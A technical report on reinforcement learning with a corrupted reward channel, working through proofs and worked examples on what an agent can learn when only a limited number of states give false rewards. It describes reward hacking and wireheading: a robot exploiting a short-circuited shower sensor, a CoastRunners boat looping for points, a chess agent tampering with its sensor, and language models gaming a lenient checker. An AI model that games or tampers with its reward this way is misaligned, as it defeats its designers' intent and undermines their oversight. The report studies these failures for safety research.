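# Reward learning when at most a fixed number of states are corrupt

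## True reward, observed reward and a limit on corrupt states

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. A faulty sensor, a bug in the scoring code or a badly chosen score can reward the learner for things its designers never wanted, and a learner that is good at collecting reward will then be good at collecting the wrong reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalised this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their model can be used to ask precisely what an agent can still learn about the intended reward, and how it should act, if it knows that the reward is false in at most a fixed number of situations but not which ones.

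### States, actions, rewards and policies

RL theory describes the world of a learner, called the agent, as a Markov decision process (MDP). Everything outside the agent is the environment, which is in one of finitely many states at each time step. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and the action. For a house robot, the states might be rooms and the actions moves between them, with T giving the probability that each move succeeds.

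A reward function assigns a number to each state. Many authors also let the reward depend on the action or the next state. Everitt and colleagues use only the state and note that this loses little generality, because a larger set of states can represent the other cases. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. The simplest policies map each state to an action, but an agent that is still learning needs a policy that depends on the whole history of states, rewards and actions.

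A textbook MDP comes with a reward function. For many real tasks, nobody can write one down. A household may want its robot to keep the place clean, for example, but cleanliness is hard to measure. Reward learning means inferring the reward function from data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) list expert demonstrations and preferences between behaviours among the usual sources of this data. Ordinary RL also becomes reward learning when rewards may be false, because the rewards the agent observes are then only evidence about a true reward it never sees.

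In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a central case of reward learning, the agent starts without any rewards. It observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Often there is no unique answer. Skalse and colleagues point out that two different reward functions can produce exactly the same expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. IRL is also vulnerable to corruption. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent always misreads its supervisor's action in one particular state, and so rates that state far too highly.

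### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one part added. It has finite sets of states and actions, a transition function, and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. Its reward function, written Ṙ with a dot, gives the true reward of each state, the one the designers want maximised. The added part is a corruption function C, which takes a state and that state's true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there, written R̂ with a hat:

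R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

A state s is non-corrupt if C(s, r) = r for every reward r. The agent receives R̂ and never Ṙ. It typically does not know T, Ṙ or C, only a class of CRMDPs that contains its environment.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which shows the maximum for as long as the robot is in there. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. Everywhere else it changes nothing. With some rewards filled in (the numbers, and the sums made from them further on, are this report's own), the robot's world looks like this:

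| State | True reward | What C does there | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, doing the dishes | 0.8 | leaves it unchanged | 0.8 |
| Hallway, idle | 0.1 | leaves it unchanged | 0.1 |
| Shower | 0 | turns any reward into 1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises observed reward will walk to the shower and stay there, earning no true reward. Corruption is a property of the state, and a corrupt state's observed reward can still equal its true reward. If the owners had given the shower a true reward of 1, the short-circuited sensor's reading would have been correct by accident.

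The second example is a real one, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the computer game CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

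The score in that game worked exactly as programmed, so DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a fault of reward design, in which a bonus meant to help the agent on its way changed which behaviour was best. Everitt and colleagues apply the same definition to it as to the shower. The true reward is a function of the boat's final position or its finishing time, whichever the designers had in mind, and C raises the observed reward on the loop. They treat wireheading, where an agent hijacks its own reward channel and sets the reward to the maximum, in the same way. A CRMDP represents the state where an error occurs and what the agent observes there, but not the cause of the error. One theorem can therefore cover both a short circuit and a careless scoring rule. This is also a simplification, since a designer who could tell the causes apart might know much more about where to look.

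### Why corruption is harder than noise

Most RL methods tolerate a noisy reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, a 2025 paper on Q-learning, uses the usual definition, in which the noisy reward is unbiased, meaning that its mean equals the true expected reward. Suppose the kitchen sensor's readings vary around a true value of 0.8. One reading may be well off, but the average of a hundred independent readings is typically ten times closer to the true value, and the agent can take as many readings as it needs.

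The observed reward in the shower is 1 on every visit. Because it never varies, a confidence interval for the shower's reward quickly narrows around the wrong number, and by ordinary statistical standards the robot should be surer of the shower than of any other state. Everitt and colleagues note that the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward. When rewards are random as well as corrupt, one of their agents revisits every state until it knows the average observed reward closely enough, which removes the noise but not the corruption.

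All of this assumes that the corruption function stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues say they made this assumption tacitly, and their open questions include the case where the corruption function changes or the agent's actions can influence it.

Work on language models gives the distinction some experimental support. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checking program gives a language model a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models on sums with decimal numbers and added known kinds of error to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number in the answer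 box, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse could happen even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start of training.

Systematic errors did not always do this damage, however. When the checker rejected correct answers written in one common format, the models learned to write them another way and lost only time. The harmful errors were excessive rewards that the learner could find and repeat, as in the shower example. Gupta and Joshi (2026) take a similar view in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, where they argue that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Their evidence is narrower than 58 studies would imply, because 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The experiments also measured error rates over answers, not the number of corrupt states, so they are evidence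 about the mechanism but not about any particular limit.

### Regret

To compare agents one needs a measure of how badly they do, and it has to be in true reward. Let G(μ, π, t) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ up to time t, from a given starting state. The regret of π is the gap between that total and the best total any policy could have reached in the same environment:

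Reg(μ, π, t) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′, t) − G(μ, π, t).

The best policy in this formula is chosen with full knowledge of μ, so regret includes the reward lost while learning. Dividing by t gives the regret per time step. If this tends to zero, the agent eventually does as well, on average, as one that knew μ from the start. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the regret per time step stays near 1, the agent is losing almost as much reward as possible.

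Since the agent knows only the class M of environments it may be in, Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it suffers in any member of M:

Reg(M, π, t) = max over μ in M of Reg(μ, π, t).

Suppose the robot's designers have tested the kitchen sensor and confirmed its reading of 0.8, but the shower's reading of 1 may be true or false. A robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 0.8 per step if the shower's true reward is 0. A robot that stays in the kitchen has a regret of at most 0.2 per step, and only if the shower's true reward is 1. The kitchen is therefore a much better choice by worst-case regret.

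Planning for the worst case can be seen as prudent because, in the motivating examples, the agent ends up in precisely the states that are corrupt. A reward-maximiser goes to those states because their observed reward is falsely high. Everitt and colleagues remark that such a coincidence would be highly unlikely if corrupt states were randomly distributed. For faults scattered at random, the worst case might be too pessimistic a standard.

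### The limit on corrupt states

Some restriction on the corruption function is unavoidable. If C may be anything at all, the observed reward has no connection with the true one, and by the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues no policy can then do better than halve the largest possible worst-case regret. Their remedy, which all their positive results rely on, is the assumption of limited reward corruption. It divides the states into safe ones and risky ones, every state that is not safe being risky, and it has two parts:

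(i) every safe state is non-corrupt;

(ii) at most q of the risky states are corrupt.

For every corruption function in the class, C(s, r) = r holds for all r in every safe state and in all but at most q risky states. The agent knows q and which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt. As an example of safe states, Everitt and colleagues suggest those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, where its makers have made it virtually certain that no corruption occurs. The limit q might be a small fraction of the number of risky states.

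The assumption reduces to ordinary RL when q = 0 or every state is safe, because no state is then corrupt. Observed and true reward coincide, and the standard methods apply. When there are no safe states and q equals the number of states, the assumption places no limit on corruption, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

A corrupt state counts once toward the limit q, whether the agent passes through it once or stays for a million steps. Other researchers limit corruption over time steps instead, which changes whether revisiting a state helps. In the Q-learning paper, a random draw at each step determines whether the agent receives a reward from the true distribution, so a second visit to a state can correct the first.

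Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of the errors, by requiring that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small ε, but rejected this because every one of their own examples violates it. In the shower the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so ε would have to be 1, which is the entire range of rewards and so restricts nothing. Circling in the lagoon earns a high score but has almost no value to anyone who wanted the race won. In these cases the errors are very large but occur in few states, so a limit on the number of corrupt states describes them well. Setting q = 1 is enough for the shower, and it leaves the observed reward informative about the rest of the house.

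The number of corrupt states also depends on how finely the designers divide the world. The short circuit corrupts one state if the robot's state is the room it stands in, but thousands if the state is its position to the nearest centimetre. With the finer division, q has to grow to match, although the total number of states grows as well. So q means little unless it is compared with the number of risky states.

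### Learning the reward and acting well

Under such a limit, an agent can learn a state's true reward only if that reward is identifiable, meaning that only one value is consistent with the agent's assumptions and everything it could ever observe. In the example above, the kitchen's reward is identifiable because the kitchen is safe, so its observed reward equals its true reward. The shower's reward is not identifiable if q is 1 or more, because a reading of 1 could come from a working sensor and a true reward of 1, or from a short-circuited sensor and any true reward. More visits to the shower cannot help, because both hypotheses always predict the same readings. Only information from outside the shower could help, such as feedback about the shower that the robot receives in another room.

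But an agent does not always need to identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in reward learning generally, ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use. Suppose the kitchen, still safe, had a true reward of 1. No state can be worth more, so staying in the kitchen is optimal whatever the shower is worth, and the robot never needs to find out the shower's true reward.

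With the kitchen's reward at 0.8, their condition fails because the best state now depends on the shower's unknown reward. A robot that stays in the kitchen still loses at most 0.2 per step, even though it has neither learned the true reward nor found the optimal policy. The quantilising agent of Everitt and colleagues also limits its loss without learning the true reward, and it needs no safe states. It picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. It never finds out which of them are corrupt, but its regret stays low if many states have high reward and few are corrupt.

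## What observed rewards can determine, with and without a limit

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers the case without a limit. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, with both ends included, and let the class M contain every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every time t,

Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M, π′, t).

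The left side is the worst-case regret of whatever policy the designers choose, which may learn from its whole history and may act at random. The right side is half the worst-case regret of the most harmful possible policy.

### The mirror argument

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Take any environment μ in the class, with true reward function Ṙ and corruption function C. Its mirror μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so as to hide this:

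Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

The rewards are evenly spaced, so 1 − r is always a possible reward. The class contains the mirror because it contains all reward and corruption functions. The proof uses the theorem's two conditions only to establish these two facts.

The observed reward is the same in both environments, since the two reversals cancel:

C⁻(s, Ṙ⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C(s, Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s).

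A policy picks its actions from what the agent observes, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities in μ and in μ⁻. At each step it earns some r in one environment and 1 − r in the other, and over t steps the two expected returns add up to t:

G(μ, π, t) + G(μ⁻, π, t) = t.

(Counting the starting state's reward as well would change t to t + 1 here and nothing in the argument.)

Now write best(μ) and worst(μ) for the highest and lowest return that any policy can expect in μ. The policy that earns least in μ earns most in μ⁻, so the best return in the mirror is t − worst(μ). The regrets of π in the two environments are then

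best(μ) − G(μ, π, t) in the original, and
t − worst(μ) − (t − G(μ, π, t)) = G(μ, π, t) − worst(μ) in the mirror.

The two regrets sum to best(μ) − worst(μ), which does not depend on π, so the larger of them must be at least half of that difference. Choosing the μ that maximizes best(μ) − worst(μ) completes the proof, because the difference is then the largest regret that any policy can have in any environment in the class.

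For the house robot, suppose that nobody has tested any of the sensors, so that no room is safe. The mirror of its house then looks like this (the numbers are again this report's own):

| Robot stays in | True reward | True reward in the mirror | Observed reward in both | Regret per step | Regret per step in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hallway | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
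| Shower | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

In every row the two regrets add up to 0.8. The robot's best strategy against this pair is to toss a coin between kitchen and shower, which gives an expected regret of 0.4 in both houses. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, even though the reward for baking may be the corrupt one and the shower's may be correct.

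Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remark that arbitrary corruption is equivalent to not knowing the reward function at all, and they extend the result to inferring rewards from human behaviour. On this reading, the theorem applies to ignorance of the reward function in general, whether or not corruption causes it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result that does not mention corruption. If the agent knows only that the true reward function belongs to some set, and that set is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. Both results hold because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its inverse.

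Half is only a lower bound, and the worst-case regret is often higher. Suppose the agent can go to any of n states and stay there (this calculation is the report's own). Whatever it observes, it spends at most a share 1/n of its time in some state. If that state has a true reward of 1 and all the others 0, the agent's regret approaches at least 1 − 1/n per step. An agent that picks a state at random and stays there achieves exactly this bound. Everitt and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one. This is true in an environment like this one, but the theorem's factor of two alone would not rule out a better agent.

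### How many corrupt states the mirror needs

The proof works only if both environments in a pair belong to the class, and a limit on corrupt states can exclude one of them. Everitt and colleagues do not work out the limit at which this happens. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose there are n states, none of them safe. In a non-corrupt state, C returns the true reward unchanged, so the mirrored function C⁻ returns 1 − x for every x, and the state is corrupt. Mirroring thus makes every non-corrupt state corrupt. If μ has k corrupt states, μ⁻ has at least n − k. Both environments respect the limit only if k ≤ q and n − k ≤ q, which is impossible unless

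q ≥ n/2.

When q is that large, the theorem still holds in full. For any transitions and any true reward function, we can leave half of the states non-corrupt (rounding as necessary) and have the corruption function turn every x into 1 − x in the rest. The corrupt and non-corrupt states swap in the mirror environment, so neither environment has more than q corrupt states. The best and worst returns depend on the transitions and the true rewards but not on C, so the largest possible regret is the same as in the unrestricted class, and every step of the proof still works. With 25 states, for example, a limit of 13 is as bad in this respect as no limit.

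States whose true reward is exactly 1/2 are an exception to the count. Such a state has the same reward in the mirror, so the corruption function C can stay unchanged there. If it does, these states drop out and the threshold becomes half of the remaining states. This holds under either of two definitions of corruption. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, call a state corrupt only when its observed and true rewards differ, whereas Everitt and colleagues consider what C would do to every possible reward.

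The pairing also fails if at least one state is safe, whatever q is. For example, if the kitchen is safe and its observed reward is 0.8, a house where the kitchen is worth 0.2 is impossible.

Below n/2 this proof fails, but regret can still be high. Everitt and colleagues describe a needle-in-a-haystack problem in which every reachable state has a true and observed reward of 0, except for one corrupt state with a high true reward and an observed reward of 0. If the agent can stay in any state it likes, the calculation with n states applies again. Every observed reward is 0, and there is a state where the agent spends at most 1/n of its time, which may be the one with a true reward of 1. The worst-case regret per step is therefore 1 − 1/n at q = 1, the same as with no limit (again this report's own inference). A few safe states known to have a reward of 0 would hardly help, since the high-reward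 state can be among the risky ones.

This result is rather discouraging if the limit is the only assumption. It explains why Everitt and colleagues also assume that high-reward states are common when they derive their regret bound for quantilising agents. The limit still greatly restricts what the true reward function can be.

### Counting the reward functions that remain

Suppose the agent has visited all n states, none of them safe, and in each state has observed a reward for that state only. There are m possible reward values, and before the visits any assignment of values to states was possible. Which true reward functions are still consistent with these observations?

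Exactly those that differ from the observed rewards in at most q states. A difference can occur only in a corrupt state, so no function with more than q differences fits. Conversely, if a function differs in q states or fewer, one can always find a corruption function to go with it, by letting C return the observed reward in those states whatever the true one is, and leaving all the other states alone. To count the functions with exactly k differences, choose the k states and give each of them one of the m − 1 values that it did not show. The total is

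N(n, m, q) = Σ C(n, k) · (m − 1)^k, summed over k from 0 to q,

where C(n, k) is here the number of ways to choose k states out of n. The formula is this report's own, but Everitt and colleagues list the functions for one small case, which serves as a check. Their agent has two states with rewards 0 or 1, observes 0 in one and 1 in the other, and knows that at most one is corrupt. Three true reward functions remain, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3.

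For 25 states, the number in the grid where Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments, and rewards of only 0 or 1, the count grows like this:

| Corruption limit q | Reward functions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 326 |
| 3 | 2,626 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 |
| 13 | 21,977,516 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 |

The last row contains all of the more than 33 million functions from 25 states to two values. At q = 1, the observations exclude all but 26 of them. More functions remain when the rewards are finer. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1 (m = 11), 251 functions fit at q = 1 and 30,251 at q = 2, although the starting number is also many orders of magnitude larger. If some states are safe, n counts only the risky ones.

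The table shows the mirror threshold. If a function differs from the observations in d of the 25 states, its mirror differs in 25 − d. At q = 12, exactly one function in each mirror pair fits, so half of all the functions fit. At q = 13, both functions fit in some pairs, and the no-free-lunch proof applies to those pairs.

Coding theorists use the same method to count the words that could have been sent, given the word received, when at most q letters changed in transmission. They can still correct errors because the sender uses only words that differ from one another in many letters, so after a few changes the received word is still closest to the one sent. Here there is no such spacing, because every reward function is admissible, including those that differ in a single state. To correct false rewards, an agent must get the spacing from another source, either several reports on the same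 state or some knowledge of which reward functions are plausible.

### Single states

Of the 26 functions that fit at q = 1, one agrees with all the observations, and each of the other 25 differs from them in one state. So for every state, there is a function that fits and gives it the other reward. The same holds for any number of reward values. If we assign any value to one risky state and leave the others as observed, at most one state is corrupt, so the resulting function fits whenever q is 1 or more. No risky state's reward, including the shower's, is therefore identifiable, however many states there are.

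Everitt and colleagues come close to this result by proving that an agent can learn the true reward under certain conditions on which states show which rewards. They note that when each state shows only its own reward, these conditions hold only if no state is corrupt. The conditions are sufficient, so failing to meet them does not by itself rule out learning, but the count does. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity about the true reward partial identifiability.

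The agent also cannot find out which states are corrupt. Mancuso and colleagues say that this is impossible in general, and cite the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem as stated concerns regret, but the mirror argument supports their claim, because a state that is non-corrupt in one environment is corrupt in the other. Under a limit, the reason is simpler. The reward function that agrees with all the observations always fits, so the agent can never rule out that every state is non-corrupt. When q is at least 1, it also can never confirm that a particular risky state is non-corrupt.

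*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* also derives a lower bound from two environments with indistinguishable observations, but in its setting corruption affects samples instead of states. The gap between its two environments shrinks to zero as the noise in the true rewards does. When the true rewards have no noise, the learner recovers them exactly by taking the median of its samples for each state and action. In the mirror argument, the gap is as wide as rewards allow even though the true rewards have no noise.

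### Averages

What the agent cannot know about one state it can know quite well about many states together. Take any set of k states. The true and observed rewards differ in at most q of them, and by at most 1 in each, so the sums over the set differ by at most q and the averages by at most

q/k.

For all 25 states and q = 1, an observed average of 0.6 means the true average is between 0.56 and 0.64. The bound and its consequences below are this report's own. For a single state (k = 1), the bound allows an error of 1 or more, so it doesn't restrict the true reward. Nor does it restrict the true average of any other set with at most q states. It gives a precise estimate only for sets much larger than q. The observations can narrow the interval somewhat, because the true average is lowest when the q highest readings in the set are all really 0, and highest when the q lowest are all really 1.

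By the same rule, a policy's average true reward differs from its average observed reward by at most the total share of time it spends in its q most visited states. When q = 1, the difference is at most 0.04 for a robot that divides its time equally among 25 rooms, but it can be as large as 1 for a robot that never leaves the shower.

In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the econometricians Horowitz and Manski (1992) found the same pattern in survey data well before anyone applied it to rewards. They assume that at most a known share λ of the data is erroneous, and that the errors can be of any size and fall anywhere in the data. The true proportion with a given property then lies within λ of the observed proportion, and no narrower bound is valid without further information. The result applies to rewards if the k states are the population and λ = q/k. For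 example, if 20 of 25 rooms show a reward of at least 0.5 and at most one room is corrupt, then between 19 and 21 rooms truly have such a reward, but the observed rewards don't determine which ones.

Manski and Horowitz also bound medians and other quantiles. With 25 states and q = 1, the true median, which is the 13th reward in order of size, lies between the 12th and 14th observed rewards. Their bounds on the median remain informative as long as λ is below one half, which is about the point at which the mirror pairs become possible. The published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995), keeps the general conclusion that one can often bound a quantity that the data do not identify.

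The older paper also helps to reconcile these fairly tight bounds with the needle in the haystack, where a limit of one corrupt state did not improve worst-case regret. Horowitz and Manski distinguish between guarding, before the data arrive, against everything errors could do and asking what remains possible afterward. Worst-case regret is of the first kind, because it covers every set of observations the agent might have met, including the one in which all rooms show 0. An agent that has seen 20 rooms at 0.8 and five at 0.1 can ignore that case. If at most one room is corrupt, the 20 rooms have an average true reward of at least 0.76, and an agent that picks one of them at random can expect at least that much per step. If it settles on one particular room instead, it is guaranteed only 0.

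## Why seeing only the current state's reward is not enough

Many learning agents eventually settle in the state they consider best when they can. Everitt and colleagues prove that two natural agents of this kind can lose almost all the available reward when only two states are corrupt, even in environments that are otherwise easy. They trace the problem to what they call self-observation, which means that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Observations from other states therefore can't contradict a falsely high reading.

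### The RL agent and the CR agent

Both agents are Bayesian. They start with a prior b, which gives every environment μ in the class M a probability b(μ) greater than zero, and they update it as they observe states and rewards. Let Ĝ(μ, π, t) be the total observed reward that policy π can expect up to time t, just as G(μ, π, t) is the total true reward. The RL agent follows the policy that maximises

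Σ b(μ) · Ĝ(μ, π, t), summed over all μ in M,

and the CR agent (for "corrupt reward") follows the policy that maximises

Σ b(μ) · G(μ, π, t), summed over all μ in M.

Given enough time, the RL agent and the CR agent both typically explore first and then exploit what they have learned. The RL agent seeks a reading of 1 for its own sake, while the CR agent treats it as evidence about the true reward. The CR agent therefore stays out of the shower if it has concluded that the shower's reading is probably false.

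Computing either policy exactly is usually infeasible, but practical methods approximate them. Q-learning converges to the RL agent's policy in simple settings. In its simplest form, it keeps a table of estimated values for each state and action. Everitt and colleagues regard cooperative IRL, in which an agent works alongside a human and infers the reward from the human's actions, as one approach to building a CR agent.

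### Easy environments

Everitt and colleagues call a class of environments easy if it meets three conditions. First, the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. Second, in every state it has an action that keeps it there. Third, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and at least a third have a true reward of 2/3 or more.

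The condition on rewards is equivalent to requiring that the k-th lowest true reward among the n risky states be at least k/n (this report's own restatement). With ten risky states, the rewards from lowest to highest must be at least 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every risky state therefore has a positive reward, and at least one has the maximum of 1.

These assumptions are generous to the agent. Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent can rarely stay wherever it likes outside toy problems and bandits, where it only chooses among options with different payoffs. They make the assumptions partly because a negative result is stronger when the task is easier. In a harder environment, an agent might fail because it fell into a trap or couldn't find the only good state among many bad ones. The assumptions rule out both, so the failure must come from the corruption. Dropping them would not lower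 a policy's worst-case regret, because that regret is the maximum over a class of environments, and dropping assumptions only adds environments to the class.

### Ten states, two of them corrupt

The theorem covers any number n of risky states and any limit q from 2 to n. For each such pair there is an easy class of CRMDPs, with at most q corrupt states, in which the worst-case regret per time step of both agents tends to

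1 − 1/n.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states, which ten states are enough to show (the numbers are this report's own). Action k takes the agent to state k from anywhere, so it can reach every state in one step and stay there by repeating the action. It visits all ten and observes 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2 and so on up to 1 in state 10. Among the worlds that fit these observations are the following two:

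| State | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | as observed | as observed |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The RL agent settles in state 10, which is the best state in world A. In world B it earns only 0.1 per step there, while the best policy would go to state 1 and earn 1, so the regret is 0.9 per step. World B is just as easy as world A because it has the same ten rewards in a different order, and only two of its states are corrupt. No policy could have a higher regret per step, since every state gives a reward of at least 0.1. With n states the lowest reward is 1/n, so the regret is 1 − 1/n per step.

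Adding uncorrupted states increases the regret. With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the regret per step is 0.999, even though 99.8 percent of the readings are correct.

The mirror argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem applies to every policy, but it typically needs half the states to be corrupt because it reverses every reward. The swap changes only the agent's favourite state and one other, but it fails against agents whose favourite can't be predicted. For example, an agent that picks one of the ten states at random and stays there has an expected reward of at least 0.55 per step in every easy world of this size, so its regret is at most 0.45.

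### Why one corrupt state is not enough for the swap

World B is impossible if q = 1 (this argument is the report's own). By the condition on rewards, some state has a true reward of 1. If a different state is corrupt and falsely shows 1, every other reading is correct, so the state with a true reward of 1 also shows 1, and the false reading can at most tie with it.

So if exactly one state shows a reward of 1, the agent can be certain that the state's true reward is 1. Without the condition on rewards, the agent could not identify any risky state's true reward at q = 1. It can here because the condition gives it information about the true rewards, in addition to what it knows about the corruption.

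Ties are still dangerous. Suppose states 1 and 10 both show 1 and the others show 0.2 to 0.9. One of the two may really be worth 0.1, and the agent cannot tell which. If an RL agent always breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered state, it loses 0.9 per step whenever state 1 is the false one. A CR agent breaks the tie with its prior, so unless the prior is exactly balanced between the two states, it also loses 0.9 in some world. The restriction to q > 1 therefore comes from the theorem's construction, and these agents can still fail at smaller q.

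Without the assumption that high rewards are common, a single corrupt state can mislead the RL agent even when there is no tie. If nine states are worth 0.9 and a tenth is worth 0 but shows a reward of 1, the agent goes to the tenth and loses 0.9 per step. The assumption protected the agent by guaranteeing that some state is worth the full 1. Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning in a gridworld with goals worth 0.9 and one worthless tile showing 1, and the learner spent almost all its time on that tile.

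### Why treating reward as evidence does not help

The CR agent has no interest in a high reading for its own sake, so its failure is more surprising. But worlds A and B produce the same observations whatever the agent does. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the probabilities of both worlds by the same factor, and the ratio between them never changes:

b(B | history) / b(A | history) = b(B) / b(A).

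The agent's choice therefore depends on its prior, and every choice is bad in some world. If the agent prefers state 10, that world is B. If it distrusts the readings enough to prefer state 1, that world is A, where nothing is corrupt. The agent might compromise on state 9, which is worth 0.9 in both A and B, but in a third world state 9 is really worth 0.1, state 1 is worth 1 and the rest are as observed. That world is also easy and has two corrupt states, and the agent's regret there is again 0.9 per step.

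A uniform prior doesn't help here. By this report's own count, with q = 2, exactly 1,411 possible true reward functions fit both the observations and the condition that high rewards are common: one matches every reading, 45 differ in one state, and 1,365 differ in two. State 10's true reward is below 1 in only 45 of the 1,411, including World B's. An agent that considers them all equally likely expects about 0.99 per step from state 10, more than from any other state, so it settles there.

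For the CR agent, the theorem needs one condition on the prior. In at least one environment of the class, once the agent has observed the rewards of all states, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than every other. Otherwise the agent might be indifferent, and the proof would have no favourite state to make worthless. The condition is weak, as Everitt and colleagues note that for non-trivial classes the priors that fail it have measure zero among all priors, though some highly uniform priors may fail it. The RL agent needs no such condition, because if only one state has an observed reward of 1, that state is its favourite under any prior.

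### What a better prior would change

A prior can be useful only if it treats corruption as more likely in some states than in others. Suppose that a corrupt state is worth 0.1 and that the agent thinks each state is corrupt with the same probability p (this calculation is also the report's own). It then expects 1 − 0.9p from state 10 and 0.9 − 0.8p from state 9, so it still prefers state 10 for every p below 1. But if the agent suspects only state 10, perhaps because it is a shower and water is known to damage sensors, it moves to state 9 once the probability p that state 10 is corrupt exceeds 1/9.

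Even this prior does not change the worst case. The agent still gives some probability to an environment where state 9 is the corrupt one, and worst-case regret does not depend on how unlikely that environment is. Only a smaller class of environments would help, for example if the designers tested state 9 and declared it safe.

The theorem gives the CR and RL agents the same worst-case regret, but their average regret can differ. If the prior matches how often each kind of corruption occurs, no policy has a lower expected regret than the CR agent, because the CR agent maximises expected true reward. The RL agent maximises observed reward, so it walks into the shower whatever it believes about the sensor. Everitt and colleagues rightly conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet", but with a good prior it can still be much better than maximising observed reward.

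Such a prior is hard to get. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent without one. The agent uses rewards to infer the true utility function, which corresponds to the true reward here, but it updates as if every observed reward were correct. If it observes a reward of 1 in a state, it rules out every utility function that assigns that state another value. It therefore expects each state's true utility to equal the reward it will observe there. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values every action exactly as the RL agent does.

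In one example, a chess program believes that losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0. The program can also tamper with its reward sensor. It prefers to fix the sensor at 1 and lose on purpose, because that reading would make it certain that losing is good.

The agent lacks a model of how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter think that an agent with a correct model could maximise the expected true reward directly, which would likely solve the problem, but they fear that such a model is too hard to specify in most contexts. They instead allow the agent only actions for which the probability it assigns to each reward reading matches the probability implied by its prior over utility functions. This rules out fixing the sensor at 1 when the agent is unsure that the outcome is worth 1. However, to show that the agent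 also learns the right utility function, they assume that readings are correct unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. This assumption fails if a shower accidentally short-circuits the sensor.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows language models falling back on their defaults in a game with two options, one of which gives a point in each round, and a source that reports the results. After four rounds, the options may swap rewards, or the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The corruption here starts at a certain time instead of belonging to certain states. A swap with an honest source and no swap with a lying one produce identical reports. Qwen2.5-72B answered "lying" in every such history where the reports had reversed, and in 19 percent of those where they had not. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 83 and 16 percent.

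Nik Khah then added one verified record of what a particular round had actually paid. A lying source in this game keeps lying, so that record is enough to show whether the source is honest. Both models now recognised a lying source almost every time, but Qwen2.5-72B still called an honest source a liar in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed.

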